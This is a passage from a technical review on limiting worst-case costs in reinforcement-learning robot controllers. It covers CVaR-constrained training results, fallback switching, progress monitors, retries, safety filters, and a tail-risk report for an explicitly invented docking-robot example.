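Another option is to limit the share of trials whose cost exceeds a threshold ℓ. The obvious way is to score each trial 1 if its cost exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise, and to constrain the mean score. If the allowed share is 2% and the policy is near that limit, a batch of 200 trials contains only about four that score 1, so the estimate is very noisy.

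Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a bound that draws on all the trials. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2} \qquad (\ell > \mu).$$

The inequality guarantees that at most 2% of trials reach the limit only if the mean is at least seven standard deviations below ℓ. Under the same assumptions as before, B's mean is 5.8 standard deviations below 120 seconds, so the inequality allows up to 2.9% of trials to reach the limit. The actual share is 2%. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give a share of about three in a billion.

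In Tangri and Calliess's own simulations, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation understated the rate of violations by a factor of about 30,000 on a navigation task and two million for a walking robot with a limited battery.

The new method kept violations rare but lost most of the return. Over 30 training runs with the walking robot, 0.2% of trials went over the limit, compared with 69% without a constraint, but the return fell from 1,321 to 81. The plain 0-or-1 score left 3.0% of trials over the limit, above the allowed 2%, with a return of 203. On the navigation task, the new method reduced violations from 51% of trials to 1.1% and the return from 69 to 4, but 13% of runs still had more than the allowed 2% of trials over the limit. None of its runs on either task met the seven-standard-deviation condition, so the low violation rates are measured results that the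 inequality does not guarantee.

### Worst-case costs on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the high-cost tails that remained after training with five algorithms that constrain mean cost. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian use a multiplier to enforce the limit, while CPO and FOCOPS use other kinds of update. The policies had to reach a goal among hazards (PointGoal1), reach a goal among more hazards and obstacles (PointGoal2), or press the correct button (PointButton1). A trial lasted up to 1,000 steps, each violation added to its cost, and the budget was 25. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 trials on new layouts and calculated its CVaR as the mean of the ten highest trial costs.

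| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
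| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of trials cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The highest figure comes from a single training run.

CPO on PointGoal1 has a mean cost of 19, which meets the budget, but its worst tenth of trials average 139. Those trials account for almost three quarters of the total cost, and the other 90% average about 6. In the other eight rows, the mean is over budget too, so checking the mean would be enough to reject those policies. The table is strong evidence that policies trained with these algorithms still have very high costs in their worst trials on such tasks, but only one row shows a policy that meets the budget on its mean and exceeds it in its worst trials.

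### Tighter constraints that did not help

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within budget with 38 further training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1. They used four approaches:

- Thirteen runs learned to predict whether a violation lay ahead, and most of these settings gave safety priority over return wherever the prediction was bad.
- Four runs added the remaining budget to the state, following Sauté RL.
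- Twelve runs adjusted the multiplier according to the tail or the spread of the last ten training trials.
- Nine runs used a quantile critic to penalise actions with a high predicted tail cost.

All four approaches failed in the same way. As the penalties grew stronger, the return on PointGoal1 approached zero, while the worst tenth of trials still had costs above about 130, and those costs often rose. On PointButton1, the return was near zero at every setting, and the worst tenth of trials had costs between 200 and 420.

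Each configuration had only one training run, so the experiment cannot rank the four approaches. A fair test of Sauté RL would need more than four runs. The CVaR at 0.1 of ten trials is the cost of the single worst trial, which is a very noisy signal for the multiplier. Still, none of the 17 PointGoal1 policies with comparable tests after training met the tail budget, which is unlikely to be due to bad luck alone.

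WCSAC's better result on PointGoal does not contradict this. Yang and colleagues controlled costs in the worst half of trials rather than the worst tenth, used an older version of the benchmark, and trained for 4.5 million steps instead of at most a million. Longer training might help, but nobody has shown that it would bring the worst tenth within budget.

### Success in locomotion

The results were much better for simulated robots that had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each step above the limit added one unit of cost, and the budget was again 25. Tetteh and Fleming used OQ-SAC, which combines a quantile critic with optimistic exploration. While collecting data, it shifts actions towards those that might have a high reward and a low cost, given how much its critics' estimates differ.

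| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
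| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

OQ-SAC met the tail budget in every training run on three of the four locomotion tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, four of the five runs met it and the fifth just missed, at 28.3. OQ-SAC did not meet the budget on any of the four navigation tasks.

The special features of OQ-SAC do not explain its success. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, it still met the tail budget when Tetteh and Fleming either replaced the tail penalty with one on the mean or removed the optimistic exploration. Setting a lower target for the mean also worked in a small test. With a training target of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian had a worst-tenth cost of 0 and a return of 1,693 on HalfCheetah. The test used only one training run per setting, so it shows that a lower target can work, but not how reliably.

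Tetteh and Fleming argue that training can control a policy's worst costs when the policy can often be both safe and successful in the same trial. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 further test trials on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% of those on Walker2d, with median returns above 2,900. On PointButton1, only 7% of trials were within budget, though some of those had high returns. On PointGoal2, the trials within budget had almost no return. A running robot can slow down a little to obey a speed limit and still cover ground. In the navigation tasks, the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty for entering them also discourages it from approaching the goal.

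A test of this idea varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the cost in the worst tenth of trials rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and that cost reached 397. These results fit the explanation, but each setting had only one training run and none met the budget.

The policy trained with two hazards did not fit the pattern. It earned a return of −0.4 and stayed within budget in 94% of trials, but the costliest tenth of trials had an average cost of 116. Its six unsafe trials therefore had an average cost of at least 177, so a high share of safe trials does not guarantee low costs in the worst ones.

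Each CVaR here is calculated from ten trials per policy, and most results come from three policies. These samples are too small to rank methods with similar figures, but their size can hardly explain the gap between OQ-SAC's figures of at most 11 in locomotion and at least 204 in navigation. Every task with a speed limit was a locomotion task and every task with hazards was a navigation task, so the gap could come from the type of constraint or from the robots, their sensors or the random layouts. Testing a running robot among hazards and a navigating robot with a speed limit would help to separate these causes.

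### How often a good mean hides a bad tail

For a larger comparison in *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) trained 175 policies, using seven methods on five tasks with five runs of each combination. Eighteen of the policies, about 10%, kept their mean cost within the budget but not their tail cost, which gives a rough idea of how common such policies are.

That share depends on how the researchers defined costs and measured the tail. They designed an artificial cost that would let a policy have a good mean and a bad tail. It combined a small penalty for large movements with an occasional spike when the sensor readings were large. They report CVaR "at 95", by which they mean the worst 5%. With 20 test trials per policy, that is the single costliest trial. If a policy had a disaster in 2% of trials, as B does, two out of three 20-trial tests would contain none.

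Hou and colleagues' own method, BCPPO, trains five separate cost critics and penalises actions on which their predictions disagree. Disagreement can indicate that the policy has little experience of a situation. When the researchers removed part of the training data, the critics' predictions disagreed more in the missing region. But the critics may also all predict the same wrong cost, or correctly predict a mean cost that doesn't reveal rare, very high costs.

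BCPPO also multiplies the disagreement penalty by λ, the multiplier for the mean cost. The penalty therefore disappears once the mean cost is within budget and λ is zero, even if the tail cost is still high. On average, λ was positive in only 14% of recorded updates, and on one task it was positive in 0.1%. No other method had both a higher mean return and a lower mean CVaR than BCPPO on any task, but the disagreement penalty may not be the reason. In shorter tests without the penalty, the tail cost fell on one task, rose slightly on another and hardly changed on the third.

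### Why learning from bad trials is slow

The most direct way to reduce CVaR is to run a batch of trials, keep the worst fraction α and adjust the policy to make those trials less costly. With 200 trials and α = 0.05, the algorithm learns from only ten. Tangri and Calliess show that, under certain assumptions, the relative variance of the estimated update is proportional to 1/(α*N*) for *N* trials. Training on the worst 1% instead of the worst 10% therefore takes ten times as many trials for the same relative precision.

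Discarding the good trials also removes the examples of what works. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success" and shows that it can stop the policy from learning. The algorithm compares the cost of each bad trial with the cost at which the tail begins. If all the trials in the tail have the same cost, the differences are zero and the policy does not change.

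A time limit can easily cause this. Suppose the docking team trains B on its worst 1% of trials, or two in 200. Four trials timed out, so the worst two both have a cost of 120 seconds, which is also the threshold, and the algorithm can't learn anything from them. If the robot happens to dock from a difficult start, that trial drops out of the tail and the algorithm doesn't use it. The team could break the ties by assigning a higher cost to time-outs that end farther from the charger.

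Researchers have proposed several general remedies. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes earlier work that starts with α near 1, which is ordinary training for the mean, and gradually lowers it. That work also draws risky conditions more often, much as importance sampling does in testing. *Return Capping* keeps every trial but limits how much a very good one can count. Another method combines a policy trained for the mean with an adjustable one. It works mainly when the cautious and ordinary actions are the same in most situations, which may well be true of B, since it docks normally in 95% of trials.

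### Lowering cost by giving up the task

A policy can often reduce its cost by doing less. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's tests with an automatically adjusted multiplier, the policy for the simulated Ant reached a return of 2,715 during training but ended with −628. It met the tail budget, with a cost of only 6.1 in the worst tenth of trials. WCSAC had similar results on Ant over three runs, with a return of −683 and a cost of 4.5 in the worst tenth.

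In navigation, some trials still had very high costs even when the robot gave up on reaching its goal. One likely reason is that a robot that stops inside a hazard keeps adding to its cost until the trial ends. Yang and colleagues saw a robot get stuck in a hazard early in training, and Tetteh and Fleming found that violations in the costliest trials accumulated over long stretches. If the robot stops somewhere harmless in most layouts, its mean cost falls, but the few trials in which it stops in a hazard can cost hundreds of units.

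Caution can also keep a policy from finding a safe way to do the task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze with a short path, where a guard sometimes appears, and a longer, safer one. An agent trained for the mean took the short path. A WCSAC agent took neither, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long path and so never explored it enough to correct the error. With optimistic exploration, a risk-averse agent learned to take the long path.

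Training a policy to reduce its worst costs does not always reduce its performance. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) added a CVaR penalty when training a simulated robot to drive to a series of goals. Over 100 trials, the robot reached 448 goals, compared with 239 without the penalty and 329 with a penalty on the mean cost. The average violation cost was about the same in all three cases, and the comparison does not include the worst violation costs in testing. Penalizing the worst 10% and the worst 5% of costs also gave identical results, so it is unclear how much the focus on the worst costs helped. Zhang and colleagues' insulin controller is a better example because training it to reduce the worst costs improved both its average and worst outcomes.

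For the docking robot, the risk that the policy learns to give up depends on which cost the team constrains. If the cost is time, standing still takes the full 120 seconds, so the policy gains nothing by it. If the cost is contact with people or furniture, standing still may look ideal. The team could then require the robot to dock in, say, 98% of trials, and compare the cost tails only of policies that do.

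## Limiting cost and delay while the controller runs

Some trials will go wrong however the docking team trains its policy, so the robot also needs rules that act during a trial. These rules can switch to another controller, restart the attempt or override individual commands. Each of these actions limits some costs, but most can also cause delays.

### Switching to a fallback controller

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common design with three parts: a high-performance controller that does the work but is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller as a backup, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller does not have to do the same job. A docking robot's fallback could be a second way of docking or simply parking by the wall.

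Lu and Mo analysed this design for linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed multiple of the current one plus noise. The learned controller runs while the size of the state is below a threshold *M*. When it reaches *M*, the fallback takes over for a fixed number of steps, called the dwell time, and then the learned controller resumes. They proved that if the fallback is stable, the long-run average cost, measured by the squares of the states and commands, stays finite for any learned linear controller, even an unstable one.

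A scalar example shows why. Suppose the state *x* is a cart's distance from its track. At each step the fallback multiplies *x* by 0.5 and the learned controller multiplies it by 1.2. Noise with mean 0 and variance 1 is then added, and *M* is 10. When the learned controller is in charge, *x*² is below 100, so the next square averages less than 1.44 × 100 + 1 = 145. When the fallback is in charge, the next square averages 0.25*x*² + 1. In both cases

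$$\mathbb{E}[x_{k+1}^2] \le 0.25\,\mathbb{E}[x_k^2] + 145 .$$

If the cart starts on its track, the mean square can therefore never exceed 145/(1 − 0.25), or about 193. Without the switch it would reach about 190 million after 50 steps.

This bound is on an expectation and does not limit the cost of any single trial. Suppose the noise is zero except for one step in a million, when it throws the cart 1,000 units to one side or the other. The variance is still 1 and the bound is still 193, but a trial that includes such a step has a squared error of about a million.

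A higher threshold reduces unnecessary switches but weakens the bound, which rises to about 770 for *M* = 20. When the learned controller is stable, switching only adds cost. With normally distributed noise, that extra cost falls faster than exponentially as *M* grows. For noise with heavier tails but a finite fourth moment, the bound on the extra cost falls only as 1/*M*.

The result for heavier tails comes from *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (Lu and Mo, 2022), which also improves the switching rule. The original bound depends on how bad the learned controller is. If the controller multiplied the state by 3 instead of 1.2, the bound would be about 1,200. The newer rule switches to the fallback when the two controllers' commands differ by more than a threshold. The learned controller can therefore never push the system far from where the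 fallback would have taken it, and the bound no longer depends on the learned controller. If the threshold is 7 and a unit command moves the cart one unit, the fallback takes over from the controller with factor 1.2 at a distance of 10, as before, and from the one with factor 3 at 2.8.

### Dwell time

If the dwell time is too short, the system oscillates around the threshold. In the scalar example with a dwell time of one step, the fallback halves a state of 11 to 5.5, the learned controller brings it back above 10 in four steps, and the cycle repeats. With a dwell time of five steps, the fallback reduces the state to about the size of the noise, and the learned controller typically needs about ten steps to reach the threshold again. The longer dwell time keeps the cart near the track for more of the time, although the learned controller is as unstable as before.

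Lu and Mo saw the same effect in a simulation where the learned controller kept improving. The state hovered around the threshold with a dwell time of 1, but when the dwell time was 30, the fallback took over once and the system then settled. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates minimum dwell times for systems whose dynamics are unknown and bounds the total number of steps spent in fallback.

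These guarantees are for linear systems with a fallback that works from every state. Real fallbacks usually work only from some states, called the recoverable region, and the switch has to happen before the system leaves that region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a safe switching rule is therefore limited by how well the designer can describe this region. In all of Lu and Mo's simulations, the fallback was to send no command, because the simulated processes settled by themselves, but a drone would need a better one.

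A threshold on the state also fails to detect most stalls. When Controller B, the learned policy in the invented docking example, makes the robot circle the charger for two minutes, the robot may never be unusually far from it. The robot has to measure time or progress to detect this kind of stall.

### Watchdogs and progress timers

A watchdog timer is a countdown that a program keeps resetting while it runs normally. If the program crashes or hangs, the countdown reaches zero and separate hardware restarts the computer or stops the machine. The timer detects a frozen program but not a robot that goes in circles, because the robot's program is still running and resetting the timer.

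A simple deadline would help the docking robot. Suppose all of B's ordinary dockings take less than 40 seconds and all six slow ones take more. If B has not docked after 40 seconds, Controller A, the hand-written one, takes over and docks in its usual average of 20 seconds. The ten bad trials then average 60 seconds each. The results are as follows (all numbers invented).

| | A alone | B alone | B, then A after 40 s |
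|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 s | 15.9 s | 14.4 s |
| Mean of the ten worst trials | 28 s | 90 s | 60 s |
| Time-outs in 200 trials | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The combination has a lower mean than either controller alone. This depends on A being able to dock from wherever B leaves the robot, which testing A from its usual starting positions does not show. The team should record where B stalls and test A from those positions.

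A progress timer can react sooner than a deadline. For example, a 15-second timer could restart whenever the robot gets at least 10 centimetres closer to the charger than its previous closest point in that trial. If the robot is circling, it soon stops getting closer and the timer runs out. Measuring the remaining route works better than measuring the straight-line distance, because the robot may need to move away from the charger to get around a pillar.

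A progress timer also needs an overall deadline. From 5 metres away, a very slow robot could restart the timer 50 times and take more than 12 minutes without the timer ever running out.

### Monitors of behaviour and progress

For tasks like folding a rope, where progress is harder to measure than distance to a charger, researchers train or calibrate monitors on recordings of the robot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents one called Sentinel, which treats erratic behaviour and lack of progress as separate problems.

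The part of Sentinel that detects erratic behaviour relies on the overlap between successive plans, which arises because many modern policies plan several actions ahead and replan before carrying them all out. A policy that is working normally mostly sticks to its plan, while one in trouble may switch back and forth between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Because these policies choose partly at random, Sentinel samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. It adds up the differences over the trial and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold that 95% of successful trials stayed below.

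This cannot catch a robot that steadily does the wrong thing or nothing at all. To catch these failures, a model that processes both images and text receives a video of the trial so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. In the tests, one such model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to catch many stalls.

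In simulated tests where most failures were due to lack of progress, the detector of erratic behaviour caught only 44% of failures. Adding the video model raised this to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. In one set of tests, GPT-4o classed every trial as a failure when given a single image instead of video.

On a real robot that pushed a chair, Agia tested ten successful and ten failed trials.

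| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic behaviour only | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Video model only | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Ten detections out of ten show only that the true rate is at least 74%, with 95% confidence.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, present FIPER, a monitor designed to give earlier warnings. It measures how unfamiliar the camera images are and how uncertain the planned actions are. By default it raises an alarm only when both measures are high over a short recent period, because policies often cope with an unfamiliar scene. They tested it on three simulated and two real tasks. The next table shows how much the results depend on the alarm rule.

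| Alarm rule | Failures detected | False alarms in successful trials | Mean time of alarm, as share of longest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, most sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, threshold from a calibrated band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal, most sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The last rule detects every failure almost immediately because it raises an alarm in nearly every trial. Detection times can also mislead because the usual definition of their mean, stated formally in *Progress Probes P²* (2026), includes only failures that the monitor caught. A monitor that misses all the hard cases can therefore look fast.

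FIPER guarantees a limit only on false alarms. If a new successful trial comes from the same conditions as the calibration trials, the chance of an alarm is at most a level that the user sets. FIPER guarantees no limit on missed failures, because that would require examples of failures to calibrate on. The guarantee also does not apply to the most sensitive threshold, which produced the 91% figure. Sentinel's detector of erratic behaviour has a similar guarantee that also does not cover missed failures.

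Monitors that work well on one task can do badly on another. When Römer and colleagues tested Sentinel's detector of erratic behaviour without the video model, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed trials and on successful ones) was 88% on the chair task and 48% on a block-sorting task, which is no better than chance. They also found that adding up a score over the whole trial identifies failures mainly because failed trials last longer, so to that extent the monitor is only measuring elapsed time, which a timer could do more simply.

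More recent monitors have the same difficulty with failures unlike those they learned from. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads signals from inside the policy's neural network. On a real task with a stove, it caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successful trials. The median warning came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. On a task with cups, it caught all six failures that involved the second cup but none of the four that involved the first, because those four trials ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned.

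### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

When failures are rare, most alarms are false. B times out in 4 of 200 trials. A monitor with FIPER's 91% detection rate and 35% false-alarm rate would catch three or four of the time-outs and raise about 69 false alarms, so about one alarm in 20 would be real. At the rates in Sentinel's chair test, about one alarm in six would be real.

Suppose every alarm hands control to A and each false alarm adds 10 seconds to a trial. The 69 false alarms then add 690 seconds, while rescuing the time-outs saves at most about 400. The robot would be slower on average than with no monitor, and the plain 40-second deadline would do much better. A sensitive monitor makes more sense when a missed failure breaks something.

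*RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors by restoring the robot and its policy to saved states and measuring whether intervening from there lowers the cost of completing the task. An accurate alarm has little value if it comes too late for any intervention to help, or if the policy would have recovered by itself.

### Retries and restarts

The simplest intervention is to try again, and how well this works depends on what changes between attempts. In the earlier docking example, where the success chance *p* varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across starts, the mean number of attempts is infinite if the robot keeps trying from the same start.

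Now suppose the robot draws a new start at random after every failed attempt. Each attempt then succeeds with the average chance, ½, whatever happened before. The expected number of attempts falls from infinity to two:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{p}\,dp = \infty \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{1}{\int_0^1 p\,dp} = 2 .$$

The chance of failing nine times in a row falls from one in ten to one in 512, and a bad start now wastes only one attempt.

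This works only if the robot can redraw the start. Suppose the chance of success is the product of two factors, one for the robot's position and one for the condition of the charger's contacts. Driving to a new position redraws the first factor but not the second. If the second factor is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected number of attempts is still infinite, because some chargers are so dirty that hardly any approach works.

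Restarting also requires a cut-off, the time after which the robot gives up on an attempt. If *T* is the duration an attempt would have and *c* is the cut-off, and every attempt has a fresh start, the expected total time is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(T,c)]}{P(T\le c)} .$$

For B with a cut-off of 40 seconds, this is 13.4/0.95, or 14.1 seconds, plus the time to drive to new starts. That is close to the 14.4 seconds for handing over to A. A cut-off of 10 seconds would be too short, since it would interrupt many dockings that were about to succeed.

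Robots that handle objects often cannot retry from a fresh scene, because a failed attempt leaves the scene as it is or makes it worse. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *FAR*, returning the arm to its starting pose after each failure but leaving the objects where they had ended up. On six simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 47% of trials with one attempt and in 59% with up to five. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 95%. On the cube-poking task, four extra attempts raised the success rate only from 36.0% to 37.3%. The policy often repeated its mistake, and in some cases also pushed the object somewhere harder to reach.

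The Failure-Aware Retry method changes the policy between attempts. A network estimates how close the robot is to success, and the method finds the actions after which this estimate fell most. It then samples moderately different actions from the policy, picks the ones the network rates highest, and trains the policy for ten short steps to prefer them. It also adds small random movements during the next attempt. All this takes a few seconds.

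With up to five attempts, the method succeeded in 63% of trials on the same six tasks. It beat plain retries in all twelve simulated comparisons, though often by only a few percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs. In a test on a subset of tasks, the random movements alone produced more than half of the gain. This is consistent with such policies getting stuck in loops, and suggests trying a little noise before anything more complicated.

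The method relies on a failure signal or a time limit, since it does not detect failures itself. Hao and colleagues also say that exploration during recovery needs to become safer, which matters for objects such as a full teapot.

### How long to wait for an obstacle

A robot facing a blocked corridor has to decide how long to wait before taking another route. Sahak and colleagues developed a way to learn this time limit from experience. For each kind of obstacle, the robot keeps a Kaplan–Meier curve of how long such obstacles stay. If the robot leaves before the obstacle does, the observation is censored.

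The robot then chooses the waiting limit *W* that minimises the expected time to its goal:

$$J(W) = \int_0^W A_{\text{clear}}(c)\,dF(c) + S(W)\,A_{\text{avoid}}(W).$$

*F*(*c*) is the probability that the obstacle has left by time *c*, and *S*(*W*) is the probability that it is still there at time *W*. *A*_clear is the total time to the goal, including the wait, if the way clears, and *A*_avoid is the total time, also including the wait, if the robot gives up waiting.

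Suppose an obstacle in a corridor leaves after 5 seconds with probability 0.7 and after 250 seconds otherwise. The rest of the route takes 20 seconds through the corridor and 60 seconds by the detour. Detouring immediately takes 60 seconds. Waiting until the corridor clears takes 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 270 = 98.5 seconds on average. Waiting 5 seconds, then detouring if the obstacle is still there, takes an average of 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 65 = 37 seconds. An obstacle that remains after 5 seconds will almost certainly stay for the full 250, so waiting longer wastes time.

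In simulation, the learned limits gave a mean time of 161 seconds, compared with 210 for the rule of waiting only for people, 218 for a robot that always waits and 265 for one that never does. A planner given the true distributions took 159 seconds, and the learned limits came within 1% of that time after fewer than 20 observations of each kind of obstacle. In a separate test, the robot estimated the mean remaining wait as 241 seconds with censored observations and 206 without them, when the true value was 246.

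A real robot also improved over 50 trips through a university atrium, but the researchers staged the obstacles according to their own distributions. The method minimises the mean, so it may choose a long wait that has a small chance of becoming extremely long. A team that wants to limit these rare, extreme waits can set a maximum for *W*.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks every command before the machine carries it out. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the filter "modifies the proposed control command as little as necessary" to meet a safety condition. The policy still controls the task, and the filter changes only commands that would be unsafe.

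Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter allows only commands for which

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h ,$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and γ is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If *h* is a robot's distance from a wall and γ is 1 per second, the robot may drive towards the wall at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second from 10 centimetres away. It can get as close as it likes but never touches the wall.

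*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) states the general result that, if a sufficiently smooth controller meets the condition in every safe state, a system that starts safe stays safe. Unlike Lu and Mo's bound, this guarantee applies to every trial. But it requires an accurate model of the machine, correct measurements and, in every safe state, a permitted command that meets the condition.

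Limited braking can violate the last requirement. At 3 metres from the wall, the rule above allows a speed of 3 metres per second. If the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) explains that when commands are limited, the set of states that look safe is unlikely to be one the system can stay in. The designer has to find a smaller set, here the states in which the stopping distance is less than the distance to the wall.

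Without an accurate model, the guarantee has to be weaker. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) learn a model from data, measure how wrong its predictions tend to be, and check whether the system would stay safe under all errors of that size. This gives a probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps from starting states like those in the data. The method trains and checks policies rather than acting as a filter, but a filter based on a learned model would have to handle the same errors.

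### How a filter can freeze a robot

A safety filter guarantees a safety property but not liveness, so the robot may never finish its task. Suppose the charger is directly behind a round pillar and the policy always steers straight at the charger. When the robot reaches the pillar, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the pillar. That is the whole command, so the robot stands still even though the policy and the filter are both working as designed.

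*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows this in a simulation with one circular obstacle. With the initial controller, the filtered system had a resting point on the obstacle's edge, and the robot ended up there from a region of starting positions. After the researchers trained the controller together with the filter, the robot reached its goal in every trajectory they show. For linear controllers, one unwanted resting point always remains, but training can make it unstable, so that a small disturbance frees the robot.

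*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) lists endless cycles and states that grow without limit among the known side effects of safety filters. With several robots, two filters can also block each other, as when two robots meet head-on in a corridor and each stops for the other.

If a robot has a safety filter, its log should record how often and how strongly the filter changes commands. If the filter keeps changing commands for many seconds while the robot makes no progress, the filter and the policy are probably deadlocked, and the robot can back up or plan a route through an intermediate point. If the filter changes nearly every command, as the safety layer did in Zhang and colleagues' insulin controller, it is in effect the controller, and the team should test it as one.

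### When the fallback is a stop

In many robots, the fallback stops the machine. Lu and Mo's bound does not cover this case unless the system recovers by itself. A cart that stops keeps its error, so the fallback factor in the scalar example is 1 instead of 0.5, and the bound, 145/(1 − 1), is infinite. When the dwell time ends, the state is still near the threshold, so the cart will probably stop again at once or after a few steps. Something else, such as a second controller, a moving obstacle or a person, has to change the situation.

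The threshold for stopping should depend on what a stop costs. Suppose a fraction *q* of alarms is real, an unstopped failure costs *H*, and a stop costs *S* whether or not it was necessary. If stopping prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

$$qH > S .$$

If one alarm in 20 is real, stopping is worthwhile only when the failure would be more than 20 times as bad as the stop. A collision with a person easily meets this condition, but a slow docking does not. *S* also depends on the place, so a robot can use a more sensitive threshold in a storeroom than in front of a fire door.

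*S* usually grows with time, so a stop needs its own time limit and a next step. The docking robot could give B 40 seconds and A another 40, then spend 20 seconds driving to a parking place and call a technician, so the call would come within 100 seconds. The exact limits matter less than having the robot wait where it is out of the way.

Even rare calls for help can raise the average substantially. Suppose A fails in one of the ten trials it takes over, and a trial that needs a technician counts as 1,200 seconds, as before. The mean for the combination is then (190 × 12 + 9 × 60 + 1,200)/200 = 20.1 seconds. This is much better than the 37.5 seconds for B alone, counting technician trials the same way, but no better than the 20 seconds for A alone. For B to be worth using, the team would have to make A's rescues more reliable or get the technician there faster.

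The figure of 1,200 seconds also holds only if the technician is free. If a shared fault like the San Francisco blackout stops 30 robots at once and one technician needs 20 minutes for each, the last robot is down for ten hours. A fleet operator therefore has to choose the stopping limits and the number of people on call together.

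## Reporting the tail and deciding whether to deploy

The people who decide whether to use a policy often did not run its tests. In the invented docking example, a warehouse manager who sees only the mean docking times will choose Controller B, the learned policy, over the hand-written Controller A. A fuller report would also show the manager the tail. The entries in the form below are invented.

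| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Start conditions | Random squares, empty storeroom | Same |
| Time limit and reason | 120 s, four times A's slowest docking | Same |
| Docked | 200 | 196 |
| Timed out | 0 | 4 |
| Hard failures | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped by an operator | 0 | 0 |
| Mean cost | 20 s | 15.9 s |
| Still running after 40 s | 0% | 5% |
| Time-out rate (upper bound) | 0% (1.5%) | 2% (4.5%) |
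| CVaR at 0.05 (upper bound) | 28 s (57 s) | 90 s (120 s) |
| Maximum in 200 trials | 30 s | 120 s, the limit |
| Training runs tested | None, hand-written | 1 |
| Takeovers by a fallback | No fallback fitted | No fallback fitted |
| Recordings | Ten slowest trials | Ten slowest trials |

The bounds are one-sided, with 95% confidence, so B's 4.5% is slightly below the top of the two-sided interval given earlier.

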